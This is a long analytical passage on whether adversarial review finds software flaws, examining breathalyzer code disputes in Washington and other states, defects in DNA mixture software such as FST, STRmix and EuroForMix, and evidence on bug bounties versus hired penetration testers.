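A better-documented problem involved how the 9510 checks the four readings it takes from two breaths. The readings tend to differ if alcohol lingers in the driver's mouth, so Washington required each one to be within 10% of their mean. The state also required the mean to be rounded to four decimal places before the limits were calculated, but the machine dropped the extra digits instead of rounding.

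The difference is tiny, but it can matter when a reading is right at the limit. Both the rule and the machine multiply the mean by 0.9 and 1.1 and truncate the results to three decimal places. Here are two invented tests:

| Four readings | Exact mean | Following the rule | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096, 0.095, 0.079, 0.079 | 0.08725 | Rounds to 0.0873, so the upper limit is 0.096 and the test is valid | Truncates to 0.0872, so the upper limit is 0.095 and it rejects the test |
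| 0.101, 0.101, 0.085, 0.082 | 0.09225 | Rounds to 0.0923, so the lower limit is 0.083 and the test is invalid | Truncates to 0.0922, so the lower limit is 0.082 and it accepts the test |

The error in the second row is more worrying, because the machine prints a result that the rule would have rejected. The Washington State Patrol reviewed about 81,000 tests and found no such case. Further analysis found eight errors of the other kind, in which the machine had rejected a valid test. The defect was therefore real, but there was no sign it had hurt a driver.

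According to the Kitsap County District Court's *State of Washington v. Austin River Keller* (2022), the state toxicologist, Fiona Couper, approved specifications in 2008 that called for truncating, then issued a rule in 2010 that called for rounding. The court found that she had known of the mismatch for over a decade. Yet in 2015 she swore in a declaration that all approved machines followed the rule, and officials used the declaration in thousands of driver's license suspension hearings.

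The State Patrol disclosed the mismatch in June 2021, when it wrote to the state's association of prosecutors. It said that someone had notified it earlier that month, but not who. Six months later, Austin Keller, whose breath test had read 0.116 and 0.117, asked the court to exclude his result. His lawyers used the flaw, but nothing suggests that they found it. A reader could have found it without the source code by comparing the 2008 specifications with the 2010 rule.

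Keller didn't claim that his result was wrong. The mean of his four readings was exactly 0.1165, so there was nothing to round or truncate. But the Kitsap court held that the state had to follow its own rules whether or not the error had harmed him, and it excluded the machine's printouts from every case in its courtroom.

The state's supreme court reversed that decision. Gordon McCloud (2024), in *State of Washington v. Austin River Keller*, agreed that the machine had never followed the rule and that Couper's declaration was untrue, but held that no statute or regulation required the machine itself to do the calculation. An expert could take the four readings, round the mean correctly and present the answer at trial.

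Justice Whitener objected in dissent that the check is supposed to stop the machine from printing an unreliable result. She also pointed out that when Couper changed the rule in 2022 to allow truncating, Couper said the rule needed to match the machine's method. That is good evidence that Couper had understood the rule to apply to the machine. But even if Whitener was right about what the rule meant, excluding Keller's result would not have made it more accurate.

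### What survived in court

| State and machine | Code findings that courts accepted | Effect on test results | Larger fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, Intoxilyzer 5000EN | False "deficient sample" reports | Reports excluded without supporting evidence | The code flaw itself |
| Massachusetts, Alcotest 7110 and 9510 | Minor flaws | None | Poorly documented calibration and withheld records |
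| Washington, Alcotest 9510 | Truncating where the rule said to round | None, after the 2024 reversal | An untrue sworn statement about the machine |

Courts in all three states accepted that the code had flaws, but only Minnesota's false "deficient sample" reports led to a lasting limit on the use of test results. In the other two states, the bigger problem was how officials ran the testing program or what they disclosed about it. In New Jersey, an overflow error in the code affected few drivers, while a coordinator's skipped temperature checks affected more than 20,000 tests.

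The courts seem to have cared most about whether anyone could still work out the correct result. New Jersey kept using a machine with a known overflow because officials could recalculate the result from the printout, and Washington allowed an expert to redo the rounding. The courts excluded results when this was impossible, because nobody can recalibrate a machine as it was in 2013 or tell from a "deficient sample" report alone whether the driver or the software was at fault.

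This pattern makes code reviews look less productive than they might be elsewhere. Testers can check a breathalyzer against known samples, so a bug that often gave wrong readings would probably have been found before any expert read the code. The remaining bugs are likely to be rare or minor. Reading the code may reveal much more when no such check is possible.

The rulings also establish less than they appear to. In Minnesota, Abrams had to decide only whether the machine was more likely than not to be reliable, on the evidence the two sides had brought him. Anderson wrote that such a decision is not "fixed in amber for all time," and drivers could return with new evidence about the code. In Massachusetts, Brennan found the 9510 reliable when inspectors had yet to find one machine with the right setting and the laboratory was still hiding hundreds of failed calibrations. His conclusion about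 the program may well have been correct, but a court can't vouch for a machine's settings or upkeep when it has seen only part of the record.

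## What did outside reviewers find in DNA genotyping software?

Software that analyzes mixtures of several people's DNA is harder to test than a breathalyzer. A laboratory can mix blood from known people, but nobody knows exactly how strongly the software's result should link each person to the mixture. So in theory, outside reviewers can learn more from reading the code of DNA software than from reading a breathalyzer's.

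### How the software weighs a mixture

Analysts examine DNA at fixed places in the genome called loci. New York City's laboratory used 15. At each locus a short pattern repeats, and the number of repeats, such as 11 or 14, is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each locus, so a mixture of three people's DNA can show up to six alleles per locus. The analyst usually can't tell which alleles came from the same person. In a small or degraded sample, some alleles may be missing and stray ones may appear.

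Analysts used to say only that a suspect "could not be excluded" from such a mixture, as New York Supreme Court's *People v. Thompson* (2019) recounts. Probabilistic genotyping software gives a number instead, called a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of it if only unknown people did

In an invented mixture of two people's DNA, each locus shows four alleles, and the suspect has two of them. If the suspect contributed, the other person must have the remaining two alleles. The chance of that is twice the product of those two alleles' frequencies, since either allele could have come from either parent. If two unknown people contributed, the four alleles could be arranged between them in 24 ways, so the chance is 24 times the product of all four frequencies.

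| | Locus 1 | Locus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the suspect's alleles | 0.10 and 0.07 | 0.40 and 0.30 |
| Frequencies of the other two alleles | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.07 |
| Chance if the suspect contributed | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| Chance if two unknown people did | 0.00504 | 0.0403 |
| Likelihood ratio | 11.9 | 0.694 |

The software treats the loci as independent and multiplies their ratios, which gives 11.9 × 0.694 = 8.3. The mixture is therefore about eight times as likely if the suspect contributed as if they did not. Locus 2 counts slightly in the suspect's favor, even though both of the suspect's alleles are in the mixture, because the other contributor would then need an unusual pair of alleles.

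New York's laboratory described a ratio between 1 and 10 as "limited" support for the claim that the suspect contributed, 10 to 100 as "moderate," 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong." Ratios below 1 support the opposite claim on the same scale. The ratio of 8.3 in the example is limited support, but it would be 11.9, or moderate support, if the program left out Locus 2.

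### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner created the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyze DNA mixtures from two or three people. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017), the office used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 until the start of 2017, and about 50 other jurisdictions sent the office samples.

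The state's forensic science commission approved FST based on a study that the office had designed and run itself, using 439 mixtures of known origin. ProPublica also reported that the expert subcommittee voted unanimously in 2010 to recommend approval without access to the source code.

Soon after casework began in April 2011, the laboratory found a problem with the program's mathematics that could skew results. It took FST offline, recoded parts of it and was using it again by July. It didn't repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission. Eugene Lien, a technical leader in the laboratory, disclosed this in an affidavit six years later. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory checked the new version by comparing results from before and after the change for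 only twelve samples.

For more than five years the office refused to let defense experts examine the program, even under a protective order, and state judges wouldn't compel it to. In 2012 a lawsuit forced it to hand over paper copies of the validation data. Clinton Hughes, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, then recruited college interns to write a program called reQBT that was meant to do the same calculations as FST. reQBT gave the same answers as FST for many of the validation samples but different answers for others. His colleague Richard Torres writes that the team couldn't work out why and worried that reQBT was at fault.

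In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, became the first to order the office to give its code to the defense. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, faced charges over two guns police had found in an ex-girlfriend's apartment. FST gave a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. Each ratio is a multiplier on the odds that Johnson's DNA was there, not the chance that it was. If Johnson had been one of 1,000 people equally likely to have left the DNA on the first gun, a ratio of 156 would raise his chance from 0.1% to about 14%.

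### The function that dropped evidence

Johnson's lawyers hired Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm in Ohio. Adams found a function that adds up the population frequencies of the alleles in the sample at each locus. If the total reaches 0.97 in any of four groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), the program leaves that locus out of the calculation without notifying the user.

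In the invented example, the frequencies at Locus 2 add up to exactly 0.97, so FST would have dropped that locus, which favored the suspect. It would then have reported moderate support instead of limited support.

The allele frequencies at a locus should never add up to more than 1, but in FST they sometimes did. One reason was that the program gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency. Dropping the locus seems to have been a quick workaround. A comment in the code describes the function plainly, so the programmers weren't hiding it from anyone who could read the code. But the office's published papers and sworn testimony had described a different method.

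Adams found the function by running the software as well as reading its code. In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) quote an email in which Adams explains that the defense team ran its copy of FST on a validation sample called Pen B. The result didn't match the office's validation study or an independent reproduction. The team traced the difference to the function, which had dropped three loci.

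The ratios at those loci should have been 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is 2.2, so leaving them out cut the overall ratio by more than half. The function made the evidence look weaker in this comparison.

Caproni's order barred Adams from discussing the details. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica then published the code, which let other people test it.

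### How often it changed a result

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran FST on the office's validation mixtures with the function switched on and off. The group had a stake in the result because it included Adams, two lawyers from New York defense organizations, and Dan Krane, who has testified about DNA software for defendants in other cases.

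The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 24%. The researchers made 1,245 comparisons between a mixture and a true contributor, and the verbal category changed in 36 of them. The ratio fell from above 1 to below 1 for three true contributors and rose from below 1 to above 1 for another.

To simulate innocent suspects, they took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed. Five of these 28,000 comparisons became false inclusions, meaning that the ratio rose above 1 for someone whose DNA wasn't there. One of the five rose from exactly 1, and the others from below 1. Five other comparisons stopped being false inclusions, so the total was 23 with or without the function.

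Adding up the changes of category in the paper's tables gives these totals:

| Person compared | Comparisons | Result became less incriminating | Result became more incriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributor | 1,245 | 24 | 12 |
| Noncontributor | 28,000 | 73 | 43 |

In the published version of the paper, Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed noncontributors' results toward false inclusion, because their plots showed that many noncontributors' ratios rose. But about 99% of noncontributors stayed in the most strongly exculpatory category with or without the function, and changes large enough to alter a category more often favored the suspect.

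The function drops loci based only on the alleles in the sample, not on the suspect's, so it can't single out loci that help the defense. Losing that information tends to move the likelihood ratio toward 1, down for a guilty person and up for an innocent one. For any one defendant, though, the missing locus could have helped or hurt, and nobody reading the laboratory's report would know it was missing. Matthews and colleagues found no sign of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage defendants.

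### Replies to Adams

The medical examiner's office called Adams's criticisms stylistic, not substantive, and continued to defend FST. Lien swore that the 2011 modification had not affected the program's methodology and so hadn't needed the commission's approval. That claim is hard to accept because the function affected nearly a quarter of the office's own test mixtures. The office also had a strong incentive to defend FST, since a serious flaw could have reopened more than a thousand cases.

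The Legal Aid Society and federal defenders complained to the state's inspector general. The state's DNA Subcommittee responded that it had "found no merit" in the allegations about the laboratory's science, and in 2018 the inspector general declined to investigate. The subcommittee was hardly neutral, because it had earlier recommended FST.

Forensic scientists in New Zealand and Australia replied in more detail. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) described the rule essentially as Adams had. For *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020), Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues built a near copy of FST's model and applied it to simulated three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus helped suspects when the locus showed six alleles and hurt them when it showed five. It usually helped suspects with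 rare alleles and often hurt those with common ones, like the suspect in the invented example.

In a 2022 paper, Buckleton and colleagues wrote that the function's behavior was undesirable but its effect appeared small, and concluded that it didn't systematically help the prosecution. John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright, who also worked on the Gasston study, are developers of STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York. They say they have no financial interest in it, but defendants have demanded STRmix's code too, so its developers have a reason to play down what code reviews achieve. Their account of FST still fits the data that Adams's side published.

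The function was a consequential defect, but the courts mostly didn't treat it as one. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), the trial judge heard Adams testify but found the office's witnesses more persuasive, and a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence. No court seems to have decided whether the function led to a wrongful conviction.

New York judge Mark Dwyer repeatedly excluded FST results, but for different reasons. In *Thompson*, he objected that FST relied on the analyst's guess at the number of contributors. For one defendant's gun, the FST analysis assumed three contributors and gave a ratio of 52.4 million. A later STRmix analysis put the number at four, which Dwyer understood to be too many for that program to give a ratio. For another, the FST analysis assumed two contributors and gave a ratio of 172 million, while an analysis that assumed three gave a ratio many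 orders of magnitude higher.

These differences are far larger than the typical effect of dropping a locus. Dwyer also criticized the office for using samples from just three people to estimate how often alleles go missing in Asian people's DNA. Scientists had raised these problems at a hearing in an earlier case, before Adams saw the program, so finding them did not require the source code.

### Whether testing could have caught it

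The office's original validation study couldn't have revealed the function, because the programmers added it afterward. Rerunning the study's 439 mixtures would have shown a difference in 104 of them, and even a random dozen would have had about a 96% chance of including an affected one. Two of the twelve samples in the laboratory's 2011 check did lose a locus. The laboratory already knew about the function because it had added it, so it needed a rule requiring it to report the change rather than a better test.

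The usual test of DNA genotyping software is whether it wrongly incriminates people who didn't contribute to the sample. If its likelihood ratios are right, on average no more than one noncontributor in 1,000 can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, so 28,000 comparisons should produce at most about 28 such ratios. FST produced one, whether the function that ignores some loci was on or off. A program that ignores some loci can still calculate a sound ratio from the rest, so it can pass this test without doing what its makers describe.

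A comparison with a second program that followed the published method exposed the problem with FST. Hughes's team noticed the mismatch through black-box testing, and Adams then explained it by reviewing FST's code. Both had an adversarial motive. The state could have commissioned a second program in 2010, but nobody with a duty to check FST did so.

### STRmix and its fifteen disclosed faults

STRmix's developers publish a list of coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio, the *Summary of miscodes*, which had fifteen entries by May 2024. Buckleton and colleagues describe how the fourteen faults known in 2022 were discovered. Laboratories that used the program found five, and the developers found nine. In eleven cases, someone separately recalculated an intermediate result and got a different answer. In the other three, someone noticed an odd result while using the program. No outside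 code review or court case led to the discovery of any of the fourteen.

According to a STRmix notice, the first fault made the software count the suspect's alleles twice in one formula. A laboratory caught it by redoing the calculation by hand. The effect was tiny, and no laboratory had to reissue a report.

The second fault was more serious. In December 2014, Queensland's health department noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether the analyst made a direct comparison or ran a database search. The developers released a corrected version within two weeks. Queensland had to issue new statements in 23 cases, while the reported ratio in another 37 stayed the same. The developers know of no case in which the fault incriminated an innocent person.

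They doubt that a code review would have found this fault, and think ordinary tests would probably have missed it too. An observant user found it by noticing that two routes to the same answer disagreed. Such a comparison works even when nobody knows the right answer, which makes it especially useful for DNA software. Finding the fault also didn't require an adversary. The laboratory gained nothing from embarrassing STRmix, but it had to defend the numbers in court.

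Buckleton and colleagues go further and argue that code review alone is ineffective. Their own list suggests some exceptions:

- Early versions started their random number generator from the day multiplied by the hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every run got the same starting number. A tester who worked normal hours would never see this, but someone reading that line might.
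- One counter went wrong above 2,147,483,647, a standard limit on the size of stored whole numbers. The developers fixed it in one series of versions and then accidentally brought it back while making the code more efficient. The program usually stopped with an error message, but it could have wrongly excluded a true contributor. Static-analysis tools and human readers can look for counters that might pass the limit.
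- In some versions, settings could change unexpectedly, depending on the timing of tasks that the computer ran at once. A test can miss a fault like this simply because it doesn't happen that day.

The lack of faults found by code review is also weak evidence when outside reviews have been rare and short. Many laboratories use STRmix every day, while an expert in a criminal case usually has a limited budget and may have to work under supervision. Buckleton and colleagues count only formal reviews by outsiders, although they say STRmix's programmers review their own code continuously. The developers also decide which faults go on the list.

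Defense experts have read STRmix's code. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) says that Adams inspected it under a protective order in a federal case. These reviews don't seem to have found any additional publicly confirmed fault that changes a likelihood ratio. In *State v. Caneiro*, a New Jersey murder case, defense expert Heimdahl testified about what code review had revealed in STRmix. The State accused Heimdahl of misciting a newspaper article and complained that most of the defense's experts had never tried the program. The defense argued that its code review had been limited and could not replace independent testing during development.

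### Open code and a rival program

Faults also went undiscovered in two programs with public code, which suggests that secrecy may not be the main obstacle to finding them. Buckleton and colleagues tested one of the programs, Lab Retriever, on the simplest possible sample, DNA from one person with no alleles missing, and found two faults that apparently nobody had noticed. Some of the allele frequencies supplied with the program were wrong, and it treated any chance of a missing allele below 5% as 5%.

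A fault in the other program, EuroForMix, had much larger effects. Developers of both programs ran them on the same mixtures of known origin. For one true contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 60 billion billion, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02, which suggested the person had not contributed. The developers checked individual loci and found one where EuroForMix was plainly wrong. Its lead developer then located the mistake.

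Correcting the mistake changed the ratio by a factor of more than 1,000 in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors and 718 of 3,198 with noncontributors. Buckleton and colleagues think EuroForMix's validation could have caught it, and assume nobody ran the right four-person tests or examined the results closely enough. They also admit that they struggled to see the mistake even after the developer showed them the exact lines. A defense expert with a few days to read the whole program would probably have missed it.

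The researchers who found this fault were competitors, but they were working with EuroForMix's developers, so the case isn't clear evidence that adversarial motives help reviewers find flaws. It does show the value of having two programs that do the same job.

### TrueAllele and the terms of access

Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, treats its source code as a trade secret, and courts have usually agreed. A California appeals court ruled in 2015 that defendants could judge the program's reliability from validation studies and expert testimony, without the code (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*).

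New Jersey courts took a different view. They had already opened breathalyzer code to defendants in *Chun*, and in February 2021 an appeals court ordered in *State v. Pickett* that the defense receive TrueAllele's source code and related materials under a protective order. The trial judge was to finish deciding whether to admit the results only after that release.

The terms of access limit what an expert can find. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* (2025) reports that the first terms offered in *Pickett* would have had the expert read the code on a device at the prosecutor's office, taking notes but no copies. An expert who can only read the code can't run a known sample and follow an unexpected result into it, as Adams did with Pen B.

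Prosecutors asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing in Suarez and Elson's *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* (2021) that testing, not code review, had revealed the problems in both FST and STRmix. They also cited an international commission of forensic geneticists, whose members included Buckleton. The commission didn't consider source code useful for finding facts in court and thought rigorous validation should be enough.

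The prosecutors were right about how the discoveries began, but they left out that, in the case of FST, Adams could run the program because a judge had ordered the office to open it to the defense.

They had a better point about the defense's failure to test the software. In a 2018 Tennessee case, Adams criticized TrueAllele's secrecy but admitted not having tested the program. An expert who asks for the code without first trying the available tests gives a judge little reason to think the code would reveal anything.

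*Pickett* was still in litigation in 2022, and no later review seems to have publicly identified a confirmed defect in TrueAllele. People outside the case cannot tell whether the program is sound, the reviewers lacked the access to find its flaws, or a protective order keeps their findings secret.

Recent rulings have favored Cybergenetics. On March 26, 2026, the federal Third Circuit upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States v. Anderson*. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* calls the precedential decision a model ruling. A Connecticut court had admitted TrueAllele results a month earlier, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility*.

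The National Law Review reports that the *Anderson* court rejected the demand for source code and relied on 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed. The court also cited a false-positive rate of 0.005% for TrueAllele, compared with 2% to 6% for human analysis. Five unrelated programs had produced similar likelihood ratios.

Agreement between programs is probably the best of this evidence, since that kind of comparison exposed the faults in FST and EuroForMix. A low false-positive rate shows that a program seldom incriminates the wrong person, but the program could still report a likelihood ratio of a billion when the correct ratio is a million.

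### Validation by developers

Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that the court considered in *Pickett* and had advised on the seventh. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology complained that developers throughout the field had done most of the studies of their own software, and said it knew of no independent group that had compared the programs. It said STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

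Prosecutors and police scientists attacked the council's report. They pointed out that its co-chair, Eric Lander, was on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, and that the council included no forensic scientists. Dwyer replied in *Thompson* that many forensic scientists, including Buckleton, had advised it. The UK government's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* also cites the council's view that developers shouldn't be the only ones to evaluate their software.

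An honest study by a developer can still miss a fault, because the developer chooses the mixtures and may not think of the conditions that cause it. STRmix's developers hadn't specifically tested the combination of circumstances that caused the Queensland fault because they thought it unlikely to occur. Peer reviewers read the paper but don't normally rerun the software.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, announced its own review of DNA mixture methods in 2017. Its 2021 draft report concluded that there wasn't enough public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of the methods, including the software. A count of 42 validation studies is less reassuring if outsiders can't examine the data behind them, but NIST's conclusion doesn't mean the methods are unreliable.

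Validation can still protect defendants if a court enforces its limits. Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* (2025) summarizes a case in which a Minnesota judge excluded testimony about a supposed five-person mixture because the laboratory's interpretation went beyond what it had validated. The defense could make that argument without seeing the software's code, by comparing the sample with the laboratory's own validation study.

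## Do bug bounties find more than hired testers?

A breathalyzer or DNA case seldom has more than a few experts on each side, so any difference between the sides could be luck. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, can draw hundreds of people to one system. The owner often also employs testers or pays a firm a fixed fee to attack it. Comparisons of bounty hunters with hired testers therefore involve far more flaws than any lawsuit, though they rarely hold access, time and skill equal.

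### From report to payment

A bounty program starts with a published scope, which lists the products that hunters may attack and the kinds of flaw that earn money. The scope can be broad. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, almost any security bug in Chrome may qualify.

A hunter who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining how to reproduce it. The program's staff then triage the report by deciding whether the flaw is real, new and within scope, and how serious it is. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe this process at Google, where they had access to internal data. Security engineers rate each report's quality and the flaw's severity and impact, then pass any bugs to the product teams. Most reports don't lead to a bug. A public table sets the maximum reward for each type of flaw, and reviewers can pay more for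 an excellent report or less for an attack that is hard to carry out. Someone who reports a known flaw usually gets nothing. Flaws are typically disclosed after the maker has fixed them.

For a penetration test, the client and a security firm agree on a scope, a fee and a number of days. The testers may get user accounts, design documents and source code, and their fee doesn't depend on how many flaws they find. Their report should also list what they examined, so the client can learn, for example, that the login system withstood four days of attack. If a bounty program gets no reports about the login system, the client can't tell whether it is secure or nobody tested it.

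Bounty hunters are much less opposed to the maker than a defendant is. A driver who challenges a breathalyzer wants the court to reject its result, while a hunter wants the maker to confirm the flaw, pay for it and keep the program running. The maker also judges the reports, and it pays more for flaws it rates as more severe. It therefore has a reason to rate flaws low, while hunters have a reason to call every flaw critical, and there is usually no independent judge to settle the dispute. Hunters' main leverage is that they can work on another company's program or sell the flaw to someone who wants to exploit it.

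### What a flaw costs

The best-known cost comparison, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome's program paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, or $1,160 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 for 190, or $3,000 each. Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, so most of the flaws came from other sources, including the browser makers' own staff.

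The researchers then compared the cost of the programs with salaries. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one developer on a browser security team cost about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable versions, the ones ordinary people use, while its most productive internal researcher found 263 flaws.

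The bounties look cheaper, but perhaps not by much. Rewards for flaws in Chrome's stable versions came to about $400,000, or $1,080 per flaw. If the top employee worked on this full-time for three years at $150,000 a year, each of the 263 flaws they found cost about $1,710. A typical employee would have found fewer, which favors the bounty. But the $1,080 leaves out the salaries of the people who triaged the reports, and employees also do other useful work, such as fixing flaws.

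Bounties are also cheap because hunters are not paid for searches that find nothing, whereas a penetration tester charges for that time. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a reward had earned only one, and that hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. A bounty saves the maker money, but each flaw could easily take more total work to find than it would with a hired tester.

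The US Defense Department claimed a much larger saving from its first bounty program, in 2016, which let hackers attack five of its public websites for 24 days. The department's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The program cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account from the government's own technology service, USDS.

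No firm did that $1 million audit, so nobody knows how many flaws it would have found. More impressively, all 138 flaws had escaped the department's earlier penetration tests. But that comparison favors the bounty hunters because they came second. Presumably the department had already fixed many of the flaws the penetration testers found, so we can't tell whether the hunters would have missed them. A second team of penetration testers might also have found flaws the first team missed.

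Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a larger dataset from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations, and also concluded that bounties are cost-effective. Ng worked for HackerOne, which profits when organizations believe this.

### Whether outsiders find different flaws

A bug bounty is worth little if outsiders find only what employees would have found anyway. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) checked whether this was true using 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. The reports went back to 2008 for Chromium and 2012 for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports.

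Outsiders and insiders reported significantly different kinds of flaw in both browsers. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that read or wrote beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory it had already released. About 79% of the outsiders' Chromium reports concerned stable versions, compared with 50% of the insiders'. Outsiders also submitted more of the reports about critical flaws.

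These differences are hard to attribute to motive. Insiders see new code first and can catch flaws before release, which would leave outsiders with more of the flaws in stable versions. The internal reports also include flaws found by automated tools. Skill probably matters too. Atefi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Votipka and colleagues, who questioned 25 testers and hackers. They found key differences in how the two groups search for flaws and develop their skills. The study is too small to show which group finds more, but it suggests that hackers would search differently even if they were paid a salary.

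Bounty hunters don't necessarily look for the flaws that attackers use. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable versions, and 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders rarely reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. These samples are small and omit any attacks that nobody noticed.

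Even people looking at the same software rarely found the same flaws. Only about 9% of the flaws in stable versions of either browser were independently discovered more than once. This low rate does not show that a huge number of flaws remained, because a flaw can be rediscovered only until the maker fixes it, which took 81 days on average for stable versions of Chromium. Rediscoveries were most common soon after the first report and then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for years.

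### What higher rewards buy

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They counted confirmed vulnerabilities and removed duplicates, so bad reports could not inflate the results. The table also gives the elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid.

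| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | About 37 | About 50 | 0.2 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.2 |

The monthly rate of discoveries in the most sensitive systems rose tenfold, though from a very low base. The rates work out to 6 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. Google's monthly spending on this tier rose by about $53,000 for three more bugs a month, or under $18,000 each, which seems good value.

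The elasticity estimate for all vulnerabilities is probably too low. The average reward rose partly because hunters were finding more of the high-reward bugs, and this makes their response to any given reward increase look weaker.

The number of people joining the program barely changed, but the higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers and led experienced hunters to concentrate on more valuable targets. Some of the extra bugs may therefore have come from work that hunters would otherwise have done for other companies' programs. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024, which could explain part of the increase. Still, the program with higher rewards received about 35% more bugs, compared with 11% more over the same period for two Google programs that kept the same posted rewards.

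This is some of the best evidence that money changes what adversarial reviewers find. It also fits the earlier stopping model, in which raising a low reward makes a big difference. It doesn't show that paying per flaw works better than paying the same people by the day, because Google didn't try that.

### Contests with a fixed prize pool

Audit contests combine features of a bounty and a commissioned audit. They are popular with developers of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. A flaw in a smart contract can let a thief empty it within minutes, so developers want reviewers to find the flaw before launch. The developers publish the code, set a deadline and offer a pool of money. Judges divide the pool among those who reported valid flaws, paying more for severe flaws and less for flaws that many people found.

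Suppose ten contest entrants find the same flaw and split its $20,000 share of the prize pool, getting $2,000 each. In a bounty program that pays only the first reporter, ten equally fast hunters would each have a one in ten chance of $20,000, which is also worth $2,000 on average. The incentive to search is the same, but a contest entrant can spend another day checking the finding, while a bounty hunter who does so may lose the whole reward. Contests should therefore attract fewer hasty reports.

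A fixed pool also has a drawback, which is that it pays the least per flaw for the worst code. A $100,000 pool pays $20,000 per flaw if entrants find five equally serious flaws and $2,000 if they find fifty. However, entrants don't know how bad the code is when they start.

Contests could provide a much fairer comparison with hired auditors than browser bounties do, since both groups can read the same source code before launch. But if the contest comes after a commissioned audit, the flaws the auditors found are already gone, as in Hack the Pentagon. A hundred entrants will also put in far more hours than three auditors. To isolate the effect of motive, a developer would have to give similar reviewers the same version of the code and the same number of hours, and pay half of them per flaw and half by the day.

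### When reports became cheap to write

Low precision was a problem for bounties long before AI could write reports. In Hack the Pentagon, only 12% of reports were valid and new, so someone had to read eight or nine reports for each flaw worth fixing. Some of the others were duplicates rather than false alarms. In the browser data, 15% of valid Chromium reports and 21% of valid Firefox reports were duplicates. A penetration-testing firm normally removes duplicates and obvious mistakes before the client sees the report, and its fee covers that work.

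AI has made the problem worse by making reports quicker to write. Bounty programs rarely fine people for false alarms, so the main deterrent used to be the time it took to write a report. If a valid flaw earns $1,000 and a report takes $100 worth of time, a hunter needs at least a 10% chance of being right to break even. If a chatbot can produce the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough. The maker still has to pay a skilled person to check each report.

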